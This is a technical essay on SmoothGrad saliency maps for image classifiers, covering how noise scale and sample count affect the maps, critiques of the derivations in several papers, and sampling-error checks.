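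Changing σ changes the frequency band that the map shows, which can reverse the ranking of two pixels. In the score sin(4πx₁) + sin(10πx₂), the two pixels produce ripples of equal height with frequencies of 2 and 5. When both pixels are at 0, the vanilla gradient is 12.6 for x₁ and 31.4 for x₂, so x₂ looks two and a half times as important. With a σ of 0.1, the smoothed gradients are 5.7 and 0.2, so x₁ looks about 25 times as important. The order switches at a σ of about 0.047. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that a user who adjusts the noise until the map looks right sees only one band, and that another setting may contradict it.

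Their low-pass result holds for any noise with a probability density, not just Gaussian noise, although other densities may suppress fast ripples more slowly. They derive it by treating the network's response as linear in the noise distribution, which they call a strong assumption that is safest for small noise. Plain SmoothGrad doesn't need this assumption, because an average over noisy copies is by definition linear in the noise distribution, however curved the network is. The ripple factor therefore holds for large σ as well.

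*DAVE* (2026), a method for explaining vision transformers, also averages over small Gaussian perturbations to filter out high-frequency artefacts. It averages an "effective transformation" extracted from the transformer, whereas SmoothGrad averages the raw gradient.

Filtering has a drawback if the fast ripples are part of what the model computes. In their separate work on softened ReLUs, Mehrpanah and colleagues define an "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the original model and those of its smoothed version, summed over the inputs. The vanilla gradient has a gap of zero. For the function with two ripples, the average squared difference is 4.86 at σ = 0.01, where the fast ripple is gone, and 5.66 at σ = 0.2, where the slow one is gone too. Removing the fast ripple therefore accounts for 86 percent of the larger gap, although that ripple moves the score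 by no more than 0.01. By this measure, losing the fast ripple is much worse than losing the slow one. Someone who considers the fast ripple an artefact would rank the two losses the other way round.

For trained networks the gap is hard to compute, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy, the change in the map's average spatial frequency, which is high for speckled maps and low for smooth ones. Across 1,000 images, SmoothGrad lowered this frequency by 27 percent for a small ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but by only 3 percent for a matching network with softened ReLUs. For networks trained on ImageNet, the drop was 6 percent for a ResNet-50 and less than 1 percent for a vision transformer. This agrees with the filter account, since noise can remove only the fast ripples that a network has. But the proxy describes how the map looks and doesn't directly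 measure the difference between the two sets of gradients.

### Squaring the gradients before averaging

Mehrpanah and colleagues extend the band-pass account to SmoothGrad-Squared. Their formula gives each frequency a weight of k² exp(−8π²k²σ²), so fast ripples should again disappear as σ grows. A single ripple is enough to test this. For f(x) = sin(2πkx), the squared derivative is 4π²k² cos²(2πkx), and its average over the noise is exactly:

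**2π²k² × [1 + exp(−8π²k²σ²) cos(4πkx)]**

The exponential from their formula appears, but it multiplies only the second term in the brackets. Noise doesn't affect the 1, so as the noise grows the average settles at 2π²k², which increases with the frequency. Squaring removes the sign of every slope, so the rising and falling parts of a fast ripple no longer cancel.

The derivation in the paper wrongly replaces a product with a convolution. The product is the gradient times the square root of the noise density, and its square is the quantity of interest, the squared gradient weighted by the density. Convolving the same two functions smooths the gradient before it is squared, which removes fast ripples, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared squares first and smooths afterwards. The published formula therefore needs the further assumption that the order makes no difference, which is false for fast ripples.

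In the two-ripple example, the plain smoothed gradient at x = 0 and σ = 0.2 is 1.05, and the fast ripple contributes nothing to it. SmoothGrad-Squared returns about 6.8, of which 4.9 comes from the fast ripple.

Noise still changes the squared map by removing the term with cos(4πkx), which depends on where x lies within the ripple, so the maps of similar images become more alike. But a pixel keeps its high value if the score responds erratically to it. The two methods may therefore need different noise scales, and users can't assume that a σ chosen to suppress fast ripples in SmoothGrad will also suppress them in the squared version. The same caveat applies to a criterion for choosing σ that Mehrpanah and colleagues base on their formula.

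### Stability in proportion to sigma

People usually expect nearly identical images to have nearly identical explanations. Lipschitz stability is a formal version of this expectation. It requires a fixed limit on how much the map can change per unit of change in the input. Sarpong and Commey list it among the properties researchers have proposed for explanation methods, and they note that vanilla gradients lack it in practice.

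Agarwal and colleagues proved that if the model's gradient never exceeds some maximum size G, there is a limit on how fast the smoothed gradient can change as the input changes. They give the limit as G/(2σ), where σ is the noise scale, so doubling the noise scale halves the maximum rate of change. The limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

This limit has the right dependence on σ, but its constant is too small. The function |x| has a maximum slope of 1, so the limit implies that its smoothed gradient changes by at most 0.5/σ per unit of x, but at x = 0 the rate is about 0.80/σ. The proof leaves out a factor of 2, and restoring it gives G/σ. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) gives the same corrected limit and shows that an absolute-value function reaches the highest rate possible. That paper concerns convex functions, but this part of the argument needs only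 a bounded gradient. The proportionality to 1/σ is what matters for choosing a noise scale.

Real functions can be far more stable than the limit requires. In the ripple example, the vanilla gradient changes at a rate of up to about 1,000 per unit of x. Smoothing reduces this maximum rate to 23 at σ = 0.01, where the limit is 431, and to 0.67 at σ = 0.2, where the limit is 22. Both limits use the constant of 0.80.

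A larger σ makes the map more stable but can move the blurred score further from the original. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* bounds the difference between the two scores by G × σ × √d, where d is the number of input values. For every σ, there are functions for which the largest difference multiplied by the map's largest rate of change stays above a fixed amount that grows with √d, so no noise scale can make both small for every possible model.

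These limits apply to the smoothed gradient and don't include sampling error. Agarwal and colleagues tested stability on small networks with two hidden layers by comparing each data point's explanation with those of ten close neighbours. With few samples, smaller noise scales gave more stable explanations, which seems to contradict the theorem. This is probably because most of the difference between neighbouring points' explanations was sampling error, which tends to grow with the noise scale. Their networks also used a smoother activation function than ReLU, so the gradients probably varied little over short distances even before smoothing.

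### The Taylor series and its failure for ReLU networks

Smilkov and colleagues had described SmoothGrad as smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, rejected that description. They expanded the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around x and averaged the result. Odd powers of the noise average to zero, while its square averages to σ² and its fourth power to 3σ⁴. For a single input, this leaves:

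**smoothed gradient = g + (σ²/2) × (second derivative of g) + (σ⁴/8) × (fourth derivative of g) + …**

For an image, the first correction is σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of g with respect to each pixel. Seo and colleagues found no term in the series that represents a smoothed gradient. They concluded that SmoothGrad adds information about higher derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it.

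The higher derivatives together produce the smoothing, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The second derivative of g is negative at a peak and positive in a trough, so the first correction lowers peaks and raises troughs. Differentiating a ripple of frequency k twice multiplies it by −(2πk)², so the series becomes the ripple times 1 − 2π²k²σ² + (2π²k²σ²)²/2 − …. This is the expansion of exp(−2π²k²σ²), which is exactly the factor from the convolution.

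The first few terms are accurate only when σ is small compared with the wavelength. For the slow ripple at σ = 0.01, the first correction alone gives a factor of 0.992, which is correct to three decimals. For the fast ripple at the same σ, it gives −3.9, which would mean that the noise inverted the ripple and made it almost four times as high. The true factor is 0.007, and the series needs more than a dozen terms to get near it. Seo and colleagues note that computing the terms for a real image network is infeasible, so they couldn't test the expansion numerically.

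The series has a more basic problem for ReLU networks, whose raw class scores consist of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Within a piece the gradient is constant, so all its derivatives are zero and every correction in the series vanishes. The series therefore gives the vanilla gradient at any noise scale. In the earlier example of |x| at x = 0.1, it gives 1 for every σ, although the smoothed gradient drops to 0.68 at σ = 0.1. The noise changes the result only through copies that cross the kink, and the derivatives at x contain no information about the other side.

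Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and they appeal to theorems showing that networks can approximate any smooth function. These theorems don't help here, because two functions can be close in value and still have very different higher derivatives. For example, the smooth function √(x² + 0.000001) stays within 0.001 of |x|. At x = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the first correction for this function is about −0.00015, while the actual effect of the noise is −0.32. Seo and colleagues also assume that the score has passed through a softmax or a similar function. That bends the linear pieces and makes the corrections nonzero, but the series still describes only the piece containing x.

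For raw ReLU scores, the smoothed gradient is exactly the sum of each linear piece's gradient multiplied by the probability that a noisy copy lands on that piece. Increasing σ moves probability from the piece around x to pieces further away. A deep network has far too many pieces to list, but SmoothGrad estimates the sum by averaging the gradients at noisy copies, since each copy lands on a piece with the right probability.

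## What happens to the maps of trained networks when the noise scale changes

Researchers study how the noise scale σ affects the maps of trained networks by comparing maps of the same picture at several values of σ. The results depend heavily on the network.

### From speckle to outline to blur

Published grids of maps mostly show the same progression as the noise increases. With little or no noise, the map keeps the scattered bright dots of the vanilla gradient. With moderate noise, the dots on the background fade and the object stands out as a connected shape. With strong noise, the shape blurs and loses its finer features. Smilkov and colleagues preferred the middle columns of their gazelle grid for this reason.

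*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* shows a grid of maps with σ at 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 of the pixel range, each with 1, 10, 50 and 100 samples. The maps explain the influence of a training photo rather than a class score, but the averaging works the same way. At a given σ, any grain that fades as the sample count rises was sampling error. The paper settles on noise of 5 to 20 percent and about 50 samples, based partly on this grid and partly on the 2017 advice. The grid covers only one training photo and one test photo.

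Some changes don't show up in such grids. In their work on spectral properties, Mehrpanah and colleagues made SmoothGrad maps for a ResNet-50 at three noise scales and marked the pixels whose derivative changed sign between them. A derivative that goes from positive to negative as σ rises must pass through zero, and at that noise scale the map scores the pixel as irrelevant. On a map of absolute values, the pixel would fade and then brighten again, without any sign that its apparent effect had reversed.

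### Moving between 10, 20 and 30 percent noise

Bansal and colleagues measured how much the maps change near the recommended range. They tested GoogLeNet (an older image network), ResNet-50 and a robust version of each on the 1,735 ImageNet photos from their vanilla gradient test, which all four networks classify correctly. For each photo and network, they compared the map at a σ of 0.2 with the maps at 0.1 and 0.3, leaving the other settings at their 2017 defaults. Their code follows PAIR's, which takes the noise as a fraction of the pixel range, so these values probably mean noise levels of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

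The maps of the robust networks changed much less. The average rank correlation between maps was 2.5 times as high for the robust GoogLeNet as for the regular one. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the regular network's average was at most 0.4, so changing the noise level by ten percentage points considerably reordered the pixels in its maps.

Bansal and colleagues illustrated the difference with the photo in the dataset for which the regular and robust ResNet-50 differed most in how stable their maps were, as measured by SSIM. As σ rose, the regular network's map became noisier and the robust network's map became smoother. This is the most extreme case, so it doesn't show what usually happens, but it shows that more noise can make a map look worse even at moderate levels. The likely reason is that sampling error grows with σ when the number of samples is fixed.

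The experiment didn't compare two maps made at the same σ with different random noise, so it can't show how much of the regular networks' average disagreement comes from σ and how much from sampling error. The robust networks' high agreement is easier to interpret, because neither the change in σ nor the fresh noise altered their maps much.

The robust GoogLeNet, like the robust ResNet-50, is less accurate on ImageNet than the regular version (50.94 percent versus 68.86 percent). Its maps also explain a different model, so they are of little use to someone who needs to understand the regular one.

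### Predictions on the noisy copies

SmoothGrad explains the same class on every noisy copy of an image. With enough noise, the network labels most copies of a gazelle picture as something else, so the map for "gazelle" mostly shows what would raise the gazelle score in those copies.

Mehrpanah and colleagues tracked how a ResNet-50's predictions change with noise by measuring their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), when all classes are equally likely.

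As the noise increased, the entropy rose at first, then fell on ImageNet and levelled off on Food101, a dataset of photos of dishes. On ImageNet, the network therefore became more confident again as less of the photo remained visible, although one would expect the entropy to keep rising towards its maximum. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest two causes. Such noisy pictures are unlike anything in the training data, and adding noise makes the input values larger. Larger inputs can produce larger class scores, which the softmax step turns into more confident probabilities.

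The maps looked worse beyond the point where the entropy stopped rising, so the paper uses the noise scale just before that point as an upper limit. Its σ values are fractions of this limit, so a σ of 0.5 means half the maximum useful noise, not a noise level of 50 percent.

Users can run the same check on their own network without computing any gradients. The check gives an upper limit for σ but not the best value below it. Entropy also doesn't depend on which class the network favours, so it would be low even if the network confidently labelled every noisy image of a gazelle as a carpet. The average probability of the class being explained would be a useful second measure.

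The network's uncertainty doesn't seem to explain why some maps change more than others. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared the squared gradient without noise to SmoothGrad-Squared maps at noise scales up to the limit for 1,000 ImageNet photos, and found no clear relationship between how much a photo's map changed and the entropy of the predictions. A photo's map can therefore depend strongly on σ even when the prediction stays confident.

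### Measuring graininess across architectures

In their work on softened ReLUs, Mehrpanah and colleagues measure grain by a map's average spatial frequency, which they call the expected frequency. They compute it in four steps:

1. Replace each value in the map by its rank, so that only the order of the pixels counts.
2. Use a Fourier transform to split the map into waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate every few pixels.
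3. Work out what share of the map's total power each frequency holds, averaging over all directions.
4. Multiply each frequency by its share and add up the results.

Suppose a map has 80 percent of its power at 2 cycles per picture width and 20 percent at 50 cycles. Its expected frequency is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50, or 11.6. If smoothing removes half of the power at 50 cycles, the shares become 89 and 11 percent, and the expected frequency drops to 7.3.

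The paper uses the change in expected frequency from the vanilla gradient to the SmoothGrad map as a proxy for the explanation gap. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, in the paper's scaled units. Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.001 from the difference between the two columns.

| Network | Training data | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
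| Same network, softened ReLU | Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Vision transformer, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, GELU | Imagenette | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.000 |

SmoothGrad barely changed the graininess of the maps from the vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. The architecture itself seems to matter more than the activation function, because the maps changed just as little with ReLU as with GELU, the smooth function transformers usually use. The maps were slightly grainier with GELU than with ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues, whose theory predicts the opposite, suggest that transformers may not fit its assumptions.

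The patches may partly explain this. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the maps of a vision transformer showed a grid of 16 by 16 pixel patches even after smoothing with 10 percent noise and 20 samples. The transformer begins by applying the same linear transformation to every patch. The patch borders are in the same place in every noisy copy, so averaging the copies can't blur them. No one appears to have tested whether this accounts for the nearly constant expected frequency. The same comparison found ResNet-50 slightly less sensitive to noise than ResNet-18, a smaller network in the same family.

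Each new architecture needs its own comparison of noise scales, because a noise level that cleans up Inception's maps may do little for a transformer's. Raising σ to make a transformer's map look as clean as a convolutional network's may leave a pattern that noise can't remove, while moving the rest of the map further from the vanilla gradient.

The table has only one SmoothGrad value for each network, so it can't be used to choose σ. Mehrpanah and colleagues computed the ImageNet values with Captum, which takes 5 samples by default. If they kept that default, some of the grain left in the smoothed maps is sampling error, and more samples might have produced a larger change.

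### Why less grain doesn't prove less faithfulness

Expected frequency measures the texture of a map, not the position of its highlights. Suppose we shift a map sideways, wrapping it around at the edges, so that it highlights the grass instead of the gazelle. Its expected frequency stays exactly the same, although the explanation is completely different. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but it is a weakness for judging faithfulness, because two maps can have the same expected frequency and still disagree.

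A large change doesn't prove unfaithfulness either. The drop from 0.390 to 0.286 shows that SmoothGrad removed fine detail from the small network's maps, but it doesn't show whether that detail influenced the network's decisions. Mehrpanah and colleagues say the measure is mainly useful for comparing explanation methods.

The measure also uses the vanilla gradient as its standard. This is reasonable for studying how the score responds to tiny changes in the image, but less so for finding the features that matter to the decision, because the gradient can miss them.

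### The dispute over what the speckle means

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision or might reflect meaningless local variation in the derivatives. They favoured the second explanation and based SmoothGrad on it. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still described the question as unsettled.

Muzellec and colleagues make the strongest case that the speckle is an artefact. Their filtered gradient predicted the model's response to small changes almost as well as the full gradient did, and better than three controls: an all-zero gradient, one with its values shuffled among the pixels, and random noise. They then developed FORGrad, which filters out the fine detail directly, using a cut-off chosen for each pairing of network and explanation method. FORGrad raised the difference between insertion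 and deletion scores for every gradient-based method they tried.

These results show that the coarse part of the gradient carries most of the useful information, but not that the fine part is false. If max-pooling passes on the value of one pixel and ignores its neighbours, the score really does respond to that pixel and not to the others. Anyone who calls the resulting pattern an artefact is judging that such small responses are irrelevant to the decision.

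The opposite view is that the speckle reflects the network's reliance on fine detail. Mehrpanah and colleagues base this on their finding that softer versions of ReLU give smoother vanilla gradients. This held on average across ten random starting points on each of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training at a fixed accuracy (60 percent for Imagenette). When they removed this cap on the larger Imagenette pictures, the networks with softer activations were less accurate. They took this to mean that fine detail helps a network classify. But the usual methods for setting a network's starting weights were designed for ReLU, so the softer networks may simply have trained less well.

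If training with noisy pictures reduces the speckle, at least some of the speckle depends on what the network learns. Smilkov and colleagues found that this training made the maps of both Inception and their MNIST network cleaner, and that adding SmoothGrad made them cleaner still. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training with noise had a negligible effect on the fine detail in their maps. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups used different networks and Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye.

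Bansal and colleagues worry that smoothing hides real differences between models. They compared SmoothGrad maps of the regular ResNet-50 with vanilla gradients of the robust one. Going from no smoothing to 800 samples raised the average SSIM by a factor of up to about 1.4, although the two networks differ in accuracy and in how they respond to noise. But both networks recognise the same objects, so their maps could also become more alike because smoothing removes artefacts, and the similarity score is compatible with either explanation.

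### Detail that changes when the network is retrained

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same test photo. In this example, the vanilla gradients differed considerably between the networks, while the SmoothGrad maps were much more alike. In their wider experiments, smoothing also made maps more consistent when the training procedure or the architecture changed.

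They also derived upper limits on two kinds of error. The stability error measures how much a map can change when one training example is replaced. Its limit falls as σ rises, in proportion to 1/σ raised to a power between 0 and 1 that depends on the training. The fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed map and the vanilla gradient, and its limit grows in proportion to σ. More noise should therefore make maps more repeatable but less like the vanilla gradient.

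The proof for the stability error rescales the noisy inputs, which keeps the class score within fixed bounds. The smoothed gradient of a bounded score shrinks towards zero as σ grows, so the difference between two networks' maps can shrink just because both maps approach zero. Their patterns may still differ as much as before. The experiments on real images are better evidence that the patterns become more alike.

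The fidelity limit requires a gradient without jumps, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks. For example, a small ReLU network can compute |x| exactly, which has a kink at x = 0 where the gradient jumps from −1 to 1. At x = 0.001, the vanilla gradient is 1, but the smoothed gradient at σ = 0.01 is only 0.08. However small σ is, some inputs are close enough to the kink to have an error this large. The worst-case fidelity error therefore doesn't shrink in proportion to σ, although inputs far from any kink may hardly be affected.

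Ye and Farnia's comparison suggests that both sides of the dispute can be partly right. Speckle that changes when the network is retrained can still be a fact about one particular network, though not about gazelles. Someone investigating why that network mislabelled a photo needs this detail, which favours a small σ. Medical researchers have used saliency maps to find which parts of a retinal photo are related to anaemia. They need a pattern that recurs across networks, which favours a larger σ. A recurring pattern may still come from a bias in the data. If most gazelle photos in both halves of ImageNet show dry grass, both networks may learn to rely on the grass, and their smoothed maps will both highlight it.

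## How many samples are needed

The usual advice to average about 50 noisy copies comes from the same 2017 paper as the advice on noise scale, and it is also based on judging maps by eye. The sampling error left after 50 samples depends on how much the gradients vary from copy to copy.

### The sampling error at one pixel

Each noisy copy of a picture gives one derivative for a given pixel. These derivatives scatter around their mean, which is the pixel's smoothed gradient. Let s be their standard deviation. The copies are independent, so the sum of n derivatives has a variance of ns². Dividing the sum by n leaves a variance of s²/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

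**standard error = s/√n**

Going from 50 to 800 samples costs 16 times as much computation and cuts the error to a quarter.

In the earlier example of a score with a fast and a slow ripple, a noise scale σ of 0.01 spreads the noisy copies over more than a full cycle of the fast ripple. The derivatives then swing by about 3.14 in either direction, so s is about 2.2. The standard error is 0.31 with 50 samples and 0.08 with 800.

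An error of 0.31 is tolerable at x = 0, where the smoothed gradient is 2.27, but at x = 0.25 the smoothed gradient is only −0.27, smaller in magnitude than the error. About one in five 50-sample estimates has the wrong sign there, compared with about one in 3,000 at 800 samples.

Many pixels in real maps may resemble the second case. Hooker and colleagues observed that the mean of the noisy gradients is small for many images, which implies that s is large by comparison. If a pixel's mean is a tenth of s, the standard error at 50 samples is 0.14 s, which exceeds the mean. At 100 samples, the standard error still equals the mean.

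### A false background from absolute values

Maps of ImageNet photos usually show absolute values. Even if the software averages the signed gradients first, taking the absolute value afterwards adds a false background. Suppose a pixel's smoothed gradient is exactly zero. Its estimate is then pure sampling error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the absolute value turns both into brightness. If the errors are roughly normal, the average brightness is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error:

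**false background ≈ 0.8 × s/√n**

Sampling error gives a pixel whose true value is zero an average absolute value of 0.11*s* at 50 samples and 0.03*s* at 800. It barely affects the average absolute value of a pixel with a strong true value, because it rarely changes the sign. Sampling error therefore brightens pixels that should be dark and reduces the map's contrast. The table compares a background pixel, whose smoothed gradient is zero, with an object pixel, whose smoothed gradient is 0.5*s*.

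| n | Average brightness, background | Average brightness, object | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 s | 0.56 s | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.11 s | 0.50 s | 4.4 |
| 200 | 0.06 s | 0.50 s | 8.9 |
| 800 | 0.03 s | 0.50 s | 18 |

With Captum's default of 5 samples, the object is only 1.6 times as bright as a background that should be black. Some maps show the largest of a pixel's three colour magnitudes, which raises the background further. If the errors in the three channels are independent, the factor of 0.8 becomes 1.3.

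More samples can't remove the background if the software takes absolute values before averaging. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the mean of absolute values is not the absolute value of the mean. If a pixel's gradients are normally distributed around zero, its brightness is then about 0.8 s for any number of samples, where s is the standard deviation of those gradients.

### Where the maps seem to settle

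Smilkov and colleagues varied the sample count on Inception with 10 percent noise. The maps became smoother as n grew, with little visible change above 50. The formula predicts this pattern even if a lot of error remains, because the first 50 samples reduce the error from s to 0.14 s, while the next 50 only reduce it to 0.10 s, which a viewer can easily miss. The test also used the lower end of the recommended noise range, so it doesn't show that 50 samples are enough at 20 percent.

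Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, tested 20 percent noise on one photo of a dog with the network VGG16. The map seemed to settle at around 50 to 70 samples. At 100, the details of the dog's face were still hard to make out, and stray dots remained along its outline. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining grain to noisy pixel values that fall outside the valid range, which more samples wouldn't fix. But the sampling error at n = 100 is a tenth of s, so it could account for some of the grain. A map with many more samples would help separate the two causes.

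Researchers often use fewer than 50 samples to save computation. Milli and colleagues used 10 in their experiments but 100 for the example maps they printed, so the printed maps had about a third as much sampling error as those in the experiments. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) used 15 samples while trying noise levels from 1 to 30 percent and reported the best configuration. With so few samples, a noise level can score best partly because its sampling error is small, so a different level might score best with more samples.

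### A bound and its limits

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the sampling error of the whole map stays below a chosen limit ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if:

**n ≥ C × (G/ε)² × ln(d/δ)**

Here G is the maximum size of the model's gradient, d is the number of input values and C is an unspecified constant in the theorem. Halving the permitted error quadruples the required n. Increasing d has much less effect. For a δ of 5 percent, the bound grows only 2.6 times when d goes from 15 to 150,528, the number of input values in a colour photo.

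The variances of all the pixels' derivatives add up to at most G², so the root-mean-square error of the whole map is at most G/√n. With 100 samples, that is at most 10 percent of G, regardless of the number of pixels. But the smoothed gradient can be much smaller than G if the noisy gradients mostly cancel. If its size is 5 percent of G, the error can be up to twice as large as the smoothed gradient itself.

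The logarithm in the bound also depends on having access to gradients, because each backward pass gives a derivative for every pixel, while each model score is a single number. C-LIME, which fits a line to the model's scores, converges to the same explanation, but Agarwal and colleagues' bound for it grows with d × ln(d/δ). The same step from 15 to 150,528 inputs multiplies that by about 26,000.

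Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer samples in their experiments than their theory suggested. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations from about 100 samples, and SmoothGrad's stability between neighbouring data points levelled off at about 200. But the models they tested had only 2, 11 or 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 units each, with a smooth activation function. An image network such as ResNet-50 has about 50 layers, 150,528 inputs and ReLUs.

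Depth probably makes the gradients more erratic. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that gradient noise grows with depth and is rather weak in simple linear classifiers. This evidence is indirect, because Woerl measured variation between networks trained from different random starting points, not between noisy copies of an image. Training matters too. SmoothGrad converged more slowly on one of Agarwal and colleagues' small models when they stopped its training early, at 86 percent accuracy instead of 96. The figure of 100 to 200 samples is therefore weak guidance for image networks.

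### Fifty samples against 800 on ImageNet

Bansal and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, using the same 1,735 ImageNet photos and four networks as their noise-scale experiment. They fixed σ at 0.15 and compared each photo's 50-sample map with its maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800 samples. They first divided each map by its largest absolute value so that the overall size of the gradients didn't affect the comparison. The table gives the average SSIM.

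| Network | Regular | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The robust networks' maps hardly changed with n. Adversarial training makes the gradient less sensitive to noise, so s stays small relative to the map and 50 samples already give a precise estimate. For the regular networks, the error at 50 samples was large enough to change the maps noticeably under all three similarity measures in the study.

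For the photo on which the regular and robust ResNet-50 differed most, the SSIM was 0.36 for the regular network and 0.92 for the robust one. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the 50-sample and 800-sample maps was over five times as large for the regular network, even though its maps looked fairly similar. Bansal and colleagues caution that such differences could matter in applications that need pixel-level precision.

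Because the error shrinks as 1/√n, a fivefold difference means the regular network would need about 25 times as many samples to be equally precise, or 1,250 instead of 50. This is only a rough estimate for the most extreme photo. Dividing by the largest value also complicates the comparison, since sampling error can inflate that value in the 50-sample map.

The experiment shows that 50 samples are imprecise, but it shows less clearly how many would be enough. It compares every map with the 50-sample map, which contributes most of the error. If each map uses fresh noise, the typical difference at a pixel is 0.17 s between 50 and 100 samples and 0.15 s between 50 and 800, where s is the standard deviation of a single sample's gradient at that pixel. Comparing the maps with the 800-sample map instead would have shown more clearly how the error falls between 100 and 500 samples.

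### More samples and the resemblance to another model

Bansal and colleagues found that smoothing makes the regular ResNet-50's maps more like the robust network's vanilla gradients, and that using more samples increases the similarity. The average SSIM was 0.239 without smoothing and rose steadily with the sample count to roughly 0.33. The trend was the same for GoogLeNet and for the other two similarity measures. They worry that users could mistake this similarity for evidence that the models behave alike.

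Going from the vanilla gradient to 50 samples introduces both noise and averaging. From 50 to 800 samples, σ stays the same and only the sampling error shrinks. This random error makes any two maps less alike, so reducing it reveals similarity that the smoothed gradient already had. The rise in similarity after 50 samples is therefore better explained by shared structure than by a distortion from using more samples. Stopping at 50 to keep the maps different would only preserve random differences.

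The shared structure might be weak evidence of how the models make their predictions. Both networks could respond to the outline of the same goblet but use it differently. Comparing the regular network's map with the robust network's map of another photo would show how much of the similarity is specific to the picture. An SSIM of about 0.33 is also far below 1, the value for identical maps.

Bansal and colleagues are right that averaging over many samples hides one real difference, which is that the regular network's gradient changes much more under noise than the robust network's. A map of s alongside the SmoothGrad map would keep that information.

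### Why stronger noise needs more samples

The required n depends on σ because σ affects both the scatter of the gradients and their mean. With very weak noise, all the copies have nearly the same gradient, so s is close to zero. As σ grows, the copies reach parts of the function with different slopes, and s rises. The slopes also start to cancel, which can shrink the mean. The table shows both effects for the two-ripple function at x = 0.

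| σ | s | Smoothed gradient | Standard error at n = 50 | n for a 10 percent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.22 | 2.27 | 14 percent | 96 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 | 2.03 | 16 percent | 122 |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 1.57 | 21 percent | 220 |
| 0.2 | 2.39 | 1.05 | 32 percent | 516 |

The percentages are relative to the smoothed gradient. From the first row to the last, s grows by only 8 percent but the smoothed gradient falls by more than half, so keeping the relative error at 10 percent takes more than five times as many samples.

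This may explain why stronger noise can make a map look noisier, as it did for the regular ResNet-50 in Bansal and colleagues' example. Software usually rescales a map to fill the full brightness range. If the true values shrink and the sampling error doesn't, rescaling makes the error more visible. This is an inference from the formula, but raising n at the same σ would test it.

Agarwal and colleagues saw the same dependence in their small models, where explanations converged faster with weaker noise. Their bound doesn't contain σ because they assume the worst possible scatter. A fair comparison of noise levels would give each level enough samples to reach a similar relative error.

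### Checking when to stop

Since the necessary n varies with the picture, the network and σ, it makes sense to measure the error instead of relying on a fixed number. One check compares two independent half-runs:

1. Make two maps of the same picture with the same σ but different random noise, using 25 samples for each.
2. Keep the signs and compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two maps across all pixels.
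3. Average the two maps to get the 50-sample map.
4. If the correlation is too low, add more samples to both halves and repeat.

The check takes almost no extra computation, because every sample also contributes to the final map. If the maps from the two halves have a correlation of r, two independent full-sized maps should correlate at about 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.6 between two 25-sample halves implies a correlation of about 0.75 between two independent 50-sample maps.

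The user can estimate how many samples are needed from R, the correlation between two maps of n samples each, because R/(1 − R) grows in proportion to n. If 50 samples give an R of 0.75, the ratio is 3. A target R of 0.95 has a ratio of 19, so it takes 50 × 19/3, or about 320 samples. The right target depends on the purpose, since finding the general region that matters takes less precision than ranking individual pixels.

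The other check tracks the standard error of each pixel. Running sums of the gradients and their squares give the mean and variance without storing every gradient map. Captum already computes both sums, and its VarGrad option returns the variance. Dividing that variance by n − 1 and taking the square root gives the standard error. Each call returns either the mean or the variance, so getting both requires two calls or a change to the code.

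In the earlier example, the four noisy copies had derivatives of 3, −3, 2 and −1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 5.69. The standard error of the mean is √(5.69/3), or about 1.4, so four samples are too few to tell whether this pixel's smoothed gradient is positive or negative.

A user could hide all values less than two standard errors from zero, but some false dots would remain. If the true value were zero for all 150,528 inputs, nearly 7,000 would still appear by chance.

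Both checks measure only sampling error. The maps from two half-runs can match almost perfectly even when σ is unsuitable, and any artefact that the architecture produces in every noisy copy will appear in both maps.

### Reducing the cost

The simplest way to use more samples is to process them in parallel. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) recommends plain sampling as the baseline that any more complicated method should beat. With n samples, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/n, and the computation required grows linearly with n. If memory is limited, Captum can split the samples into smaller batches, which gives the same kind of average but takes longer.

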